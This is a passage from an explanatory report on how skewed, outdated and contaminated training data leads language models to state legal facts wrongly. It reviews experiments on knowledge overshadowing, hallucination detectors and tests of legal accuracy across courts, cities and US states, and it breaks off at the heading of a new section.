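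Courts also don't usually revise old opinions when the law changes. When the Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 2022, the text of *Casey* stayed the same, as did the decisions that had applied it over the previous thirty years. Lawyers check whether a case is still good law in a citator, a separate index of how later courts have treated it. A model trained only on the opinions has to learn that a case is no longer good law from later opinions, and there are few of these at first.

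Age is a poor guide to whether a law is still in force, so deleting everything old would not work. *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026) uses statutes dating back to 1799, because colonial laws still apply in Bangladesh. *LegalOne* (2026), by contrast, keeps legal documents from the past five years and favours statutes now in force. In Norland, a strict five-year limit would remove many web pages with the twenty-one-day deadline. It would also remove *Harrow v. Pell*, a 2009 case that is still good law.

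### Unequal treatment in the record

A judgment can be accurate and still pass on unequal treatment that happened before the case reached the judge. Suppose two Norland men each carry an illegal knife, but police search people only in the neighbourhood where one of them lives. Only that man is convicted, and the next judge to sentence him will correctly record that he has offended before. A collection of such judgments would link his neighbourhood to crime more strongly than people's actual behaviour justifies.

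Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, measured one way this happens. They linked American federal records from arrest to sentence to compare people arrested for the same crimes with similar criminal histories. Differences in alleged crime, criminal history and other initial characteristics explained most of the large raw gap between the sentences of Black and white defendants. But Black defendants still received sentences almost 10% longer than comparable white defendants did.

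Prosecutors' initial choice of charges accounted for most of the remaining gap. A Black arrestee's odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence were 1.75 times those of a comparable white arrestee. Comparing only people convicted of the same charge would hide this disparity. Training a model on judgments would hide it too, because judgments state the charge but seldom mention a lesser one the prosecutor could have brought.

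Groups may differ in the crimes they are charged with, their records or the evidence against them, so a disparity in outcomes does not by itself show prejudice. The raw gap in this study would have greatly exaggerated any unequal treatment after arrest, and even the remaining 10% could partly reflect unrecorded facts about the cases. But adjusting for such differences can also hide prejudice. If police arrest one group more readily, its members will have longer records, and comparing people with equal records will treat the effect of policing as a legitimate difference.

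Legal documents can also contain prejudiced language. Henderson and colleagues note that some decisions in the Pile of Law may rest on older precedents from legal systems that discriminated by race. They expect slurs in recent documents to be mostly quotations, such as a judge's account of what a supervisor called an employee, because professional rules forbid lawyers and judges from using slurs themselves. Those rules don't prevent subtler stereotypes, and a lawyer may even feel obliged to use one if it helps a client, for example when defending someone accused of sexual assault. Henderson and colleagues could not measure how common such stereotypes are in the data.

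Removing this material would damage the record of the law. A model cannot explain *Brown v. Board of Education* without text about the segregation that the case ended.

### Fabricated cases in the record

Hallucinations can become training data. A chatbot invents a case, a lawyer cites it in a brief, and the brief goes into a public court file. A developer later collects court files and trains a new model on them, including the brief. The Pile of Law already includes more than a million court filings, although these predate the release of ChatGPT.

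Judges can add fabrications too. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) reports that in July 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion that misdescribed rulings and contained made-up quotations. More often, a judge names a fake case to condemn it, as in *Mata v. Avianca*.

Westlaw and Lexis now put a warning above opinions that discuss unverified citations. Westlaw's note says that the citations are not the court's own and that links to them are unavailable. Lexis is introducing a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark, and plans to let readers jump to each suspect citation and see what is wrong with it. Both databases had sometimes linked fake cases to real ones with the same citation. On 5 June 2026, UNC Law Library counted 889 marked decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw.

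These warnings seem to work for lawyers. In the same count, only one other court had cited the fake *Varghese* case from *Mata*, and it did so while disciplining a lawyer. But the publishers add the warnings to their own copies, so a developer who collects the original opinion from a court's website doesn't get them, though the judge's own words will usually make clear that the case is fake. An unnoticed fabrication is more dangerous, because nothing in the brief distinguishes it from a real citation.

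None of these counts shows that a later model has learned a fake case from a court file. To show that, researchers would need to find the fake case in a model's training data and compare the model with one trained without it. Developers' current disclosures are too vague for researchers to find the case in the data. Seeing an old fake in a new answer would not be enough evidence either, because a model could invent the same plausible name twice by chance.

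### Which errors to expect

The table matches each feature of the data to a kind of bias and to the error it is likely to cause. Fabricated cases are wrong data rather than bias, but they belong in the comparison because they can cause similar errors.

| Feature of the data | Kind of bias | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly American and European text | Coverage skew | Misstating the law of other countries, or giving the American rule instead |
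| One country supplies most of a language's case law | Spurious correlation | Giving a lawyer in Lisbon the Brazilian rule |
| Few lower-court and unpublished decisions | Coverage skew | Inventing a trial court's order |
| No text from most settled disputes | Coverage skew | Misjudging how often ordinary claims succeed |
| Constant quotation of famous cases | Coverage skew | Citing a famous case in place of the relevant one |
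| More text on old law than on its replacement | Coverage skew | Giving Norland's twenty-one-day deadline |
| Unequal policing and charging, and stereotypes in legal argument | Social bias | Blaming the person whom a stereotype suggests |
| Fabricated citations in court files | None (wrong data) | Citing a fake case that an earlier model invented |

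## How can skewed training data turn into false statements?

The errors in that table are predictions. A model may misstate the law of an obscure court for reasons unrelated to how much text about that court was in its training data. To test for a cause, researchers have to change the training data, keep everything else the same, and see whether the errors change. Two teams have done this with text they created. One varied how often competing facts appeared, and the other varied how consistently a surname was paired with attributes such as a birthplace. Both got false answers even though every statement in the training data counted as true.

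### A common fact displaces a rare one

When a question contains several conditions, a model may answer as if one were missing. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo-7B, a model with a public training corpus, for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers call this knowledge overshadowing, in which a common fact displaces a rarer, related one when the model answers.

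Suppose, as an invented example, that landlords in Norland have thirty days to return a deposit, while those in Eastmark, a large neighbouring state, have fourteen. Every page in the training corpus is correct and up to date, but 5,000 pages are about Eastmark's deadline and only 100 are about Norland's. The question "How many days does a landlord in Norland have to return a deposit?" differs from the same question about Eastmark by one word. A model that always answered "fourteen", whatever the state, would be right for 50 pages out of 51, so training does little to make its answer depend on the state. When the Norland lawyer asks, the model may answer "fourteen".

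To measure the effect, Zhang, Li and colleagues count only wrong answers that repeat the common fact. Their relative hallucination rate is

*R* = HR/RR

In the example, HR is the share of Norland questions that the model answers with "fourteen days", and RR is the share of Eastmark questions that it correctly answers the same way. If HR is 49% and RR is 96%, *R* is HR divided by RR, or 0.51. Dividing by RR adjusts for models that have not fully learned the common fact. A reply of "twenty days" to the Norland question would be false but would not count toward HR, because it comes from neither state.

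The team then trained existing models further on made-up facts that the models could not already know, such as a future date for a psychologist's research. For every rare statement, the training data contained 10, 25, 50 or 100 common ones. The table gives the relative hallucination rate, in per cent, for Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023.

| What the model had to learn | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
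|---|---|---|---|---|
| When an event happened | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Where an event happened | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| A person's gender | 57.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 | 68.2 |
| Who is *not* a renowned physicist, and similar | 72.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Sequences of random tokens | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |

The common answer displaced the rare one more often at each step from left to right. The rare answer was always in the training data, so missing information doesn't explain the errors. The rates are very high, though, because the team built the data to make two statements compete, and a real statute differs from a neighbouring one by more than one word. The increase is therefore better evidence than any single figure.

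### The log-linear law

In ordinary language, nobody can count every way of stating a fact. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, avoided the problem by training models from scratch on random tokens, where they could set the counts exactly. They varied three quantities, one at a time. Relative popularity, *P*, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. Relative length, *L*, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare fact. Model size, *S*, is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and ran from 160 million to 13 billion. They found that

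*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*ₒ)

*R*(*L*) = β log(*L*/*L*ₒ)

*R*(*S*) = γ log(*S*/*S*ₒ)

where the remaining symbols are constants fitted to the results. Multiplying any of the three quantities by ten therefore adds a fixed amount to the hallucination rate.

Suppose α is 0.3 (with logarithms to base 10) and *P*ₒ is 1. These values, like the rest of the example, are invented. With 5,000 pages on Eastmark and 100 on Norland, *P* is 50 and *R* is 0.51. If bloggers then write another 5,000 pages about Eastmark, *P* rises to 100 and *R* to 0.60. The model gets worse at Norland law even though the new pages are accurate and nobody has removed any pages about Norland. Adding 100 pages about Norland to the original corpus would instead lower *R* to 0.42.

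Norland's deadline appears a hundred times in the training data, which might be enough for a model to learn it if Eastmark's did not appear fifty times as often. The singleton-rate bound addresses a different problem, that of facts that appear only once.

A short distinguishing detail is easy to lose in a long prompt. If the Norland question has 15 tokens and "Norland" is one of them, *L* is 15. Adding a long account of the tenancy that never repeats the state's name would make *L* much larger. Zhang, Li and colleagues illustrate this with a variation on Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box may be alive or dead. When they asked GPT-4o about a cat that was dead when it went into the box, the model put the chance of it being alive at zero. When they surrounded the word "dead" with a longer description of the box, the model put the chance at 50%. This is a single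 anecdote, and nobody retrained GPT-4o to check the cause.

The formulas can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit but a share of answers cannot exceed 100%, a level Llama-2-7B had already reached on random tokens. Within that range, they worked fairly well. When the team used formulas fitted to random tokens to predict the error rates of models trained further on ordinary sentences, the predictions were off by 8.0% on average, which would be four percentage points if the true rate was 50%. In the table of earlier results, the rates for places rise roughly as the formula predicts, but the rates for dates rise faster at high ratios.

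Zhang, Li and colleagues explain overshadowing as overgeneralisation. A model is useful because it can apply patterns to unseen sentences, but here it applies a pattern to an exception. In the 2024 experiments, a training setting that encourages generalisation also increased this kind of hallucination. Their mathematical argument supports the explanation less strongly. It shows that a limit on the model's error about the *common* fact falls as *P* and *L* rise, which fits the explanation but does not prove that errors about the rare fact must increase.

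### A real corpus, and larger models

OLMo's training corpus, Dolma, is public, so Zhang, Li and colleagues could compare the model's mistakes with its data. By their count, Dolma mentions male AI scientists 431 times and never mentions female ones. It mentions female nurses 112,177 times and male nurses 5,124 times, and when they asked the model for outstanding male nurses, its list included a woman and a man from football. The model also answered "Albert Einstein" when they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity.

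This check is much weaker than the training experiments. The paper reports only five questions, all answered wrongly, which is too few to show how often such errors happen or whether the model does better on subjects with balanced data. The counts are also doubtful. OLMo correctly named Fei-Fei Li among the female AI scientists, so Dolma presumably mentions at least one. In the Einstein example, the common kind of statement outnumbered the rare kind by less than two to one, which suggests that the word "not" is itself a source of errors.

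The evidence that larger models overshadow more is mixed. On random tokens, the average overshadowing rate in one family of models rose only from 77.3% at 160 million parameters to 82.1% at 2.8 billion, with almost no change in between. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the largest model in the family did slightly better than the smallest.

Larger models generally recall facts better. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of publications and others with fewer than 50. References were more accurate when the model was larger and when more literature existed on the topic. Among 16 models of known size, those two factors explained 60% of the variation in quality. This doesn't contradict the overshadowing result, because the test did not set a common fact against a rare one. A larger model may be more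 likely to have stored Norland's deadline and still give Eastmark's.

Overshadowing can also come and go while a model is training. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) traced it to attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words in a prompt to one another. The paper found that heads focused on the distinguishing words appeared as the effect weakened, and that some of them disappeared when it strengthened. An overshadowing rate measured at one point in training may therefore not describe the finished model.

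### A pattern fills in a missing fact

Wang and colleagues ran experiments on a pattern that can be used in place of knowledge. Each of their 20,000 imaginary people has a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and an employer's city. A rule links surnames to attributes, and ρ measures its strength. When ρ is 0.9, someone who knew only a person's surname could guess an attribute correctly about nine times in ten.

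The researchers trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on profiles of 10,000 of these people, each described in 50 ways. They then trained the models to answer questions about people in the profiles and to reply "I don't know" about anyone else. The final test covered 5,000 people from the profiles and 5,000 others, with the same mix of names in both groups.

As ρ rose, the models recalled fewer facts about people whose profiles they had learned, and they declined fewer questions about unknown people. The same happened with larger models. In a closer analysis, Wang and colleagues found almost no false answers about known people. Recall fell because the model answered "I don't know" to questions about them. The false answers concerned unknown people, to whom the model tended to assign the attributes associated with their surnames.

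So this experiment does not show a pattern overriding a stored fact. The obvious case in which a model could contradict its own data is a known person whose birthplace breaks the surname rule, and the model hardly ever did so. In the overshadowing experiments, however, the model gave the wrong answer even though the right one was in the data.

The legal counterpart is a decision that the model has never seen. If one judge wrote 90% of Norland's housing decisions, a model that names that judge as the author of an unfamiliar one will be right 90% of the time. Its confidence is justified on average, but a lawyer can't tell from the answer whether it is wrong in her case. Wang and colleagues apply a stricter standard and count any answer about a stranger as a hallucination, because the stranger does not exist.

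### Why a confident error is hard to detect

Many methods of catching hallucinations look for signs that a model is unsure. One such sign is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible outputs:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

If the Norland chatbot gives ten page numbers a probability of 10% each, the entropy is 2.30 (with natural logarithms). If it gives "fourteen days" 95% and "thirty days" 5%, the entropy is 0.20. A filter that flags anything above 1 would catch the invented page number but miss the wrong deadline. Pesaranghader and Li (2026) warn in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that entropy fails when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer with high certainty.

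Wang and colleagues tested five detectors. Three use token probabilities, one uses a score computed from the model's attention, and one is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The team asked the model for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data, then changed their middle names to create people who did not exist and asked again. A good detector would flag only the answers about the invented people. Some detectors did well at ρ = 0, but all got worse as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most were of little use. The same thing happened when the team added the profiles to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model.

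The misleading pattern can also lie in how a question is worded. In a further experiment, a particular phrasing was paired with a particular profession. As that link grew stronger, a detector that had been almost perfect became much less accurate, and the models again declined fewer questions about unfamiliar people. This may matter for law because legal writing is full of standard phrasing, but nobody has tested it there.

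Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that confidence is a poor guide here. In their setup, each question is a point on a sphere, and its answer is +1 or −1. Over a share ρ of the sphere, a pattern predicts the answer 99% of the time. Over the rest, the answer is random, with both values equally likely, so a model can get it right reliably only by memorising it. The model's output at a point *x* is a number *f*(*x*), and its size, |*f*(*x*)|, measures confidence. A filter rejects any answer whose confidence is below a threshold τ.

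The filter works only if the model's confidence is high on questions it trained on and low on new ones. Wang and colleagues proved that this condition fails for a class of models that memorise all their training examples and still generalise well. As the training data grow, such a model's expected confidence about new questions in the patterned region approaches the average answer there, 0.98 (0.99 − 0.01), so any threshold below 0.98 lets those answers through. In the coin-toss region, confidence about new questions approaches zero, so the filter catches those answers.

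A model could avoid this problem by working like a lookup table, confident only about exact matches, but it would then be useless for new questions. The proof concerns kernel regression, a simpler method that, under certain conditions, behaves like an infinitely wide neural network. The proof makes the experimental results less surprising but does not establish how GPT-5 or any other commercial model behaves.

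### GPT-5 and the Wikipedia test

Nobody outside OpenAI can adjust the training data of GPT-5, so Wang and colleagues needed a stand-in for ρ. They used questions from SimpleQA and measured how often the people and things named in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Here *A* is the set of articles that mention the question's entities, and *B* is the set that mention the answer's entities. If 300 articles mention a judge, 500 mention a court, and 100 of these mention both, *J* is 100/700, or about 0.14.

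The team ran GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, ten times on each question and sorted the results into five groups by overlap (*J*). At higher *J*, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often, including when it was wrong. The team could run the five detectors only on the two smaller models, because the detectors need access to a model's internal workings. The detectors got steadily worse as *J* rose, and most were barely better than chance in the top group.

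In one example, a model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" overlaps with the association about eight times as strongly as with the academy. A model could make the same kind of mistake on a legal question by naming the court where a well-known judge usually sat instead of the one that decided the case.

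This test is weaker evidence than the one with imaginary people. Wikipedia is only part of these models' training data. Nobody varied the overlap while holding the questions constant, so questions with a high overlap may differ in other ways that make a model confident.

### Errors of ignorance and errors of association

In an error of ignorance, such as an invented page number, the model knows nothing useful about the subject and guesses. In an error of association, such as giving a neighbouring state's deadline, the model knows a good deal about the subject but follows a strong, misleading link. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that texts often mention alongside him, when he was born in Honolulu.

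To separate errors of association from errors of ignorance, they asked LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual questions. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how far its predictions shifted. They classed a wrong answer as an error of association if its shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers. By this test, 1,406 of the 8,787 wrong answers (16%) came from association and the rest from ignorance. The 16% is a rough figure because the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since some correct answers must also fall below their own average.

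Association errors were concentrated on popular subjects, which Cheang and colleagues identified by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular subjects, 94% of all answers were errors of ignorance and 1% were errors of association, compared with 34% and 14% for the most popular. The model therefore made far fewer errors on the most popular subjects, but nearly 30% of the errors it did make on them were errors of association.

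The same safeguards work less well on errors of association than on errors of ignorance. Cheang and colleagues found that, inside the model, a misleading association looked much like a correct memory. They scored detectors by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on errors of ignorance but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors of association. When the researchers trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong, it declined 82% of those it would miss through ignorance and 33% of those it would miss through association.

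*Dunmore v. Castle Estates* is probably an error of ignorance, meaning a guess, while Eastmark's fourteen days would be an error of association, learned from the training data. Asking the same question twice catches guesses better than learned errors, so it would be more likely to expose *Dunmore* than the fourteen days.

### Tests from 2026

Newer models still make errors of association. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled out one of them. The models had to pick the right name without searching. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, DeepSeek's rate fell to 10.6%.

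The researchers also asked about the decisive facts in two separate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, answered both correctly in 61% of the cases where it had picked the wrong scientist, so it could supply the facts but hadn't used them. Across all models and settings, at most 5.5% of errors came with wrong answers to both questions. When the prompt included full profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight set-ups made no errors.

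A lawyer's question can have the same structure, as does the one about the appeal in a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. A model might state both the thirty-day and sixty-day rules correctly when asked about each, but still answer "thirty" when a question mentions the department only in passing.

Hu and colleagues blame unequal frequencies in the training data, but one of their results complicates this explanation. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61% of the questions, and every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the others. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, for example, was wrong on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the others. They conclude that models are drawn to the wrong answer by specific links, such as one between a scientist and an award, and not by fame in general.

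That is compatible with knowledge overshadowing, which also concerns links between particular conditions and answers. But they did not count how often those links appear in any training corpus, so the frequency explanation remains untested for these models. Their theorem does not establish it either, because it assumes that the prompt favours neither candidate, which leaves frequency to decide the outcome.

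A multiple-choice test in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gives more support to the idea that fame affects which answer a model chooses. The researchers kept the question and the correct answer the same and changed only the wrong options, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 58.7% when every wrong option was more popular than the right one and 67.3% when every wrong option was less popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.4% and 64.6%, respectively.

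The paper's most striking figures show a very strong correlation between choosing popular options and being wrong, but they are less informative than they look because, when the right answer is always the least popular option, any wrong choice must be a more popular one. Making the wrong options more popular hardly changed the accuracy of the smaller open models. Llama-3-8B, for instance, scored 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% with very popular ones. Some famous names may be easy to rule out, as a famous but irrelevant case might be for a lawyer.

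### How much of this happens in legal answers

The training experiments prove that an imbalance in otherwise accurate data is enough to cause confident errors, but not how many of the errors in legal answers it causes. Applying the log-linear law to a real deadline would require knowing how many texts in a model's corpus state that deadline and how many state competing ones, which developers do not disclose. The law's constants also come from experiments with random tokens and made-up facts, on models much smaller than those lawyers now use. Many legal tools retrieve the statute before answering, which may reduce errors caused by a more common rule, much as the profiles did for the scientists.

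Tests on legal questions have found errors that these mechanisms could explain, but they have not established the cause. *Place Matters* (2025) found that hallucination rates on legal questions varied by place, and suggested that the amount of online text about each law might be responsible, but did not set out to test this. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that the language of a question influences which country's institutions a chatbot assumes the user means. A model that has learned to link a language with one country would behave this way.

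*CrossLex* (2026) comes closer to the Norland example. It tests models on the same legal problem in China, California and Germany, and some of its wrong options use another jurisdiction's rule. A test like this can reveal whether a model tends to choose a widely discussed rule over the one that applies. But a model may also choose the wrong rule because it never learned the right one or misread the facts.

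To separate these causes, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models on real legal text, one on the full corpus and one on the corpus with most of the Eastmark pages removed. If the second model made fewer mistakes about Norland, the difference would measure how many mistakes the imbalance had caused.

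## Do models know the law of some courts and places better than others?

Without such an experiment, the evidence about real courts and places comes from asking trained models similar questions about each and comparing their errors. Dahl and colleagues tested four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They drew 15,000 cases in equal numbers from the US Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals below it, and the district courts, where most federal cases begin.

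The models answered fourteen kinds of question in more than 800,000 queries. The easiest asked whether a case existed, which court decided it, where to find it and who wrote the opinion. Others asked whether the court had affirmed or reversed the decision below, or in what year a later court overruled the case. The hardest asked about a case's facts, history and holding. On questions with a recorded answer, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, with the other two in between. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates are less useful than the finding about where the errors occurred.

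### Famous courts and famous cases

Across all questions with recorded answers, the models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about the district courts. Coverage skew would produce this pattern, since far more text repeats Supreme Court decisions than district court ones. But the questions also account for part of the pattern, as GPT-4's results show. The table gives GPT-4's hallucination rates as percentages. For holdings, the figure is the percentage of answer pairs that contradict each other, which is a lower bound on the hallucination rate.

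| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0 | 49 | 83 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80 | 96 | 92 |
| Which earlier case does it cite? | 83 | 96 | 93 |
| What is its citation? | 69 | 47 | 27 |
| What did the court hold? | 60 | 83 | 77 |

Each level of court has its own series of volumes, so the citation in the question about courts shows the level. That leaves one possible court for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeal and 94 for a district court case. Random guesses would be wrong 0%, 92% and 99% of the time, so the error rate on this question would rise steeply from the Supreme Court to the district courts even for a model with no information about any of them.

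When asked for citations, GPT-4 did best on the district courts, against the overall pattern, while the other three models did best on the Supreme Court. GPT-4 may have declined more of these questions, which would have lowered its hallucination rate, though the models seldom declined. When asked about holdings, all four models contradicted themselves a little less on district court cases than on court of appeals cases, and two did no better on the Supreme Court than on the district courts. These rates come from only 100 cases per court level. GPT-4 did better on the Supreme Court than on the courts of appeals for most questions, but the evidence of a further decline at the district courts is weak.

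Most federal appeals courts cover a region, called a circuit. For cases after 1981, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, the Second, which includes New York, and the Third and First, also on the East Coast. They tended to do worse on circuits in the middle of the country. This mostly fits the common view of which circuits matter most, but the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. If influential courts get more coverage and coverage prevents errors, that circuit should have been among the models' best. It hears many challenges to federal agencies, which may make questions about its cases harder, but Dahl and colleagues offer no tested explanation.

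Comparing Supreme Court cases with one another avoids the problem of unequal numbers of possible courts. Dahl and colleagues ranked these cases by PageRank, a score that is higher for decisions cited by many cases, especially heavily cited ones. Error rates fell as prominence rose. For every model except Llama 2, they fell much faster past the 90th percentile, so most of the improvement was in the top tenth of cases. A lawyer who tested a chatbot on cases she remembered from law school would therefore have overestimated its accuracy.

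Errors were most common for the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases and least common for those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice. Errors on new cases could be due to sparse coverage in the training data, since these cases have had little time to attract citations. These errors matter in practice because a new decision is often the one that has changed the law.

### Favourite judges, false premises and misplaced confidence

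When the models wrongly identified who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, they named certain judges more than others. Llama 2 named Joseph Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion, far too often. PaLM 2 tended to name John McLean, who is better known for his dissents than for opinions of the court, so fame might explain the errors naming Story but hardly those naming McLean. A model could learn to overuse a name from its training data, as with the judge who wrote most of Norland's housing decisions, but nobody has counted how often these names appear in the models' training text.

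Dahl and colleagues also asked two kinds of false-premise question. One asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, and the other asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a case it had never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the false dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases, and gave a year for 53% of the cases that had never been overruled. PaLM 2 accepted nearly every false premise.

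Llama 2 accepted almost none of the false premises, but it often rejected a question on the grounds that the case or the judge did not exist, when both did. In a separate test that asked whether real cases existed, with sample answers in the prompt, Llama 2 got every one wrong. A model that rejects every premise will reject the false ones, but it will be useless for questions whose premises are true.

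Finally, they measured calibration. To estimate a model's confidence in an answer, they drew ten more responses to the same question and took the share that matched. The expected calibration error is

ECE = E[ |*X* − E[*Y* | *X*]| ]

where *X* is the confidence, *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is an average. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and only 40% of them are right, that group contributes an error of 0.5. PaLM 2 had the lowest error, 0.057, followed by GPT-3.5 at 0.099, GPT-4 at 0.190 and Llama 2 at 0.421. GPT-4 was therefore right more often than PaLM 2 but gave a worse indication of when it was wrong. All four erred towards overconfidence.

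A mathematical correction to the confidence scores cut GPT-4's error to 0.033 and Llama 2's to 0.035. For Llama 2, it did this by lowering every score to 0.3 or less. These scores match the model's accuracy on average, but they can't help a lawyer decide which answers to trust.

### The same problem in three cities

Tests on federal case law reveal little about how well models know the law elsewhere, and countries are hard to compare because their laws differ in number and form. *Place Matters* therefore starts from people's problems instead of laws. It takes 100 requests for advice from Reddit, split equally among housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic. It then removes local details and sets each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

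Three models from late 2024 answered each question and summarised a law that supported the answer. The researchers sampled every answer ten times and kept the most frequent version, which left 900 answers. Two lawyers looked up the laws and checked the summaries. They labelled a summary with errors a minor hallucination if it was still right in most essentials, for example if it cited a slightly wrong subsection, and a major hallucination otherwise. The table shows the percentage of answers with any hallucination, followed in brackets by the percentage with a major one.

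| Model | Los Angeles | London | Sydney | Is the link with place significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 (13) | 58 (40) | 55 (38) | Only for major hallucinations |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45 (25) | 57 (36) | 65 (46) | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48 (34) | 49 (36) | 63 (54) | Only for major hallucinations |
| All three | 45 (24) | 55 (37) | 61 (46) | Yes |

The chi-square test compares the counts with those expected if place made no difference. The models hallucinated in 483 answers, so each city would be expected to have about 161. Los Angeles had 136, London 164 and Sydney 183, a spread that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times (χ² = 14.99). This somewhat overstates the certainty, because the test treats the 900 answers as independent, but all three models answered the same questions and may find the same ones hard. When each model is tested separately, the link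 between place and major hallucinations reaches the usual 5% threshold for all three, but the link with hallucinations of any kind reaches it only for Claude.

This table understates Gemini's hallucination rate. Gemini replied that no written law applied to 75 of its 300 questions, and the study counts such replies in the total but not as hallucinations. Leaving them out raises its overall rate from 53% to 71%. The order of the cities stays the same.

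The results for Sydney suggest that the city matters less than the kind of law. Sydney had the lowest hallucination rate of the three cities on employment law, at 41%, and the highest on housing law, at 79%. Australian employment law is mostly national, while each state has its own tenancy law. The models hallucinated in 39% of answers that cited the national Fair Work Act and in all 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, Sydney's state.

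Coverage skew would predict this, since a national statute presumably attracts more web pages than a state one. But other Australian states have tenancy acts with the same name, and a model may have confused them. Los Angeles law may also have been easier to cite, because the models' answers there drew on 37 different laws, mostly a few large California codes, compared with 78 in London.

### Fifty states, one question

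American states offer a better test, since researchers can ask an identical question about each of them. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, did so with the federal survey of unemployment insurance that Afane and colleagues later used. They scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

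When the models had no documents to consult, their average F1 ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi. Mississippi is one of the less populous states, so the amount of text that a large population generates cannot fully explain the differences between states.

Giving the models state law to read helped more with less populous states. The gain was 0.30 for Idaho and only 0.05 for California, and across the states it correlated with population at −0.40. The models may already have known California's law and had more to learn about Idaho's, or California's law may be harder to search. A comparison of the gains with 2,970 measures of state policies and institutions showed no significant link.

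F1 is also a poor measure for comparing states, because it depends on the share of right answers that are "yes". A model that always said "yes" would score 0.67 in a state where half the right answers were "yes" and 0.40 in one where a quarter were, even though its answers would reflect no knowledge of either state's law. The models in this test were small or are now old.

*Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) tested two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in October 2026 on a question much like the one about Norland and Eastmark. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, has income limits that vary by state. The models were asked for three of these limits in every state and the District of Columbia, 153 figures in all, and answered from memory with little or no reasoning. They gave the right limits for pregnant women and infants in 48% to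 68% of their answers, but for parents in only 21% to 28%.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current figure, twice in a row, for 25 of the 153 items, and Claude did so for 10. For example, one answer gave New Mexico's limit for infants as 405% of the federal poverty level, which is New York's limit. These counts leave out any answer that had been correct for the right state at any time since 2018. Claude's answer of 41% for Oklahoma's limit for parents was left out because it matched Oklahoma's own 2018 limit as well as Iowa's current one. If Feng had counted every match with another state, the totals would have been 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for Claude. Under the strictest check, they fell to 15 and 8.

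Current models do give one state's rule for another's, but they also repeat outdated law. Claude gave a state's own outdated figure for 22 items, more than twice as often as it gave another state's figure. For a question about Norland's deadline, the state's old twenty-one days and Eastmark's fourteen would both be realistic errors.

Feng also looked for a sign of knowledge overshadowing by testing whether figures a model knew for one state tended to appear as its answers for other states. The result was not significant for either model. Only 35 states had a figure that no other state shared, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

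### Smaller countries and other languages

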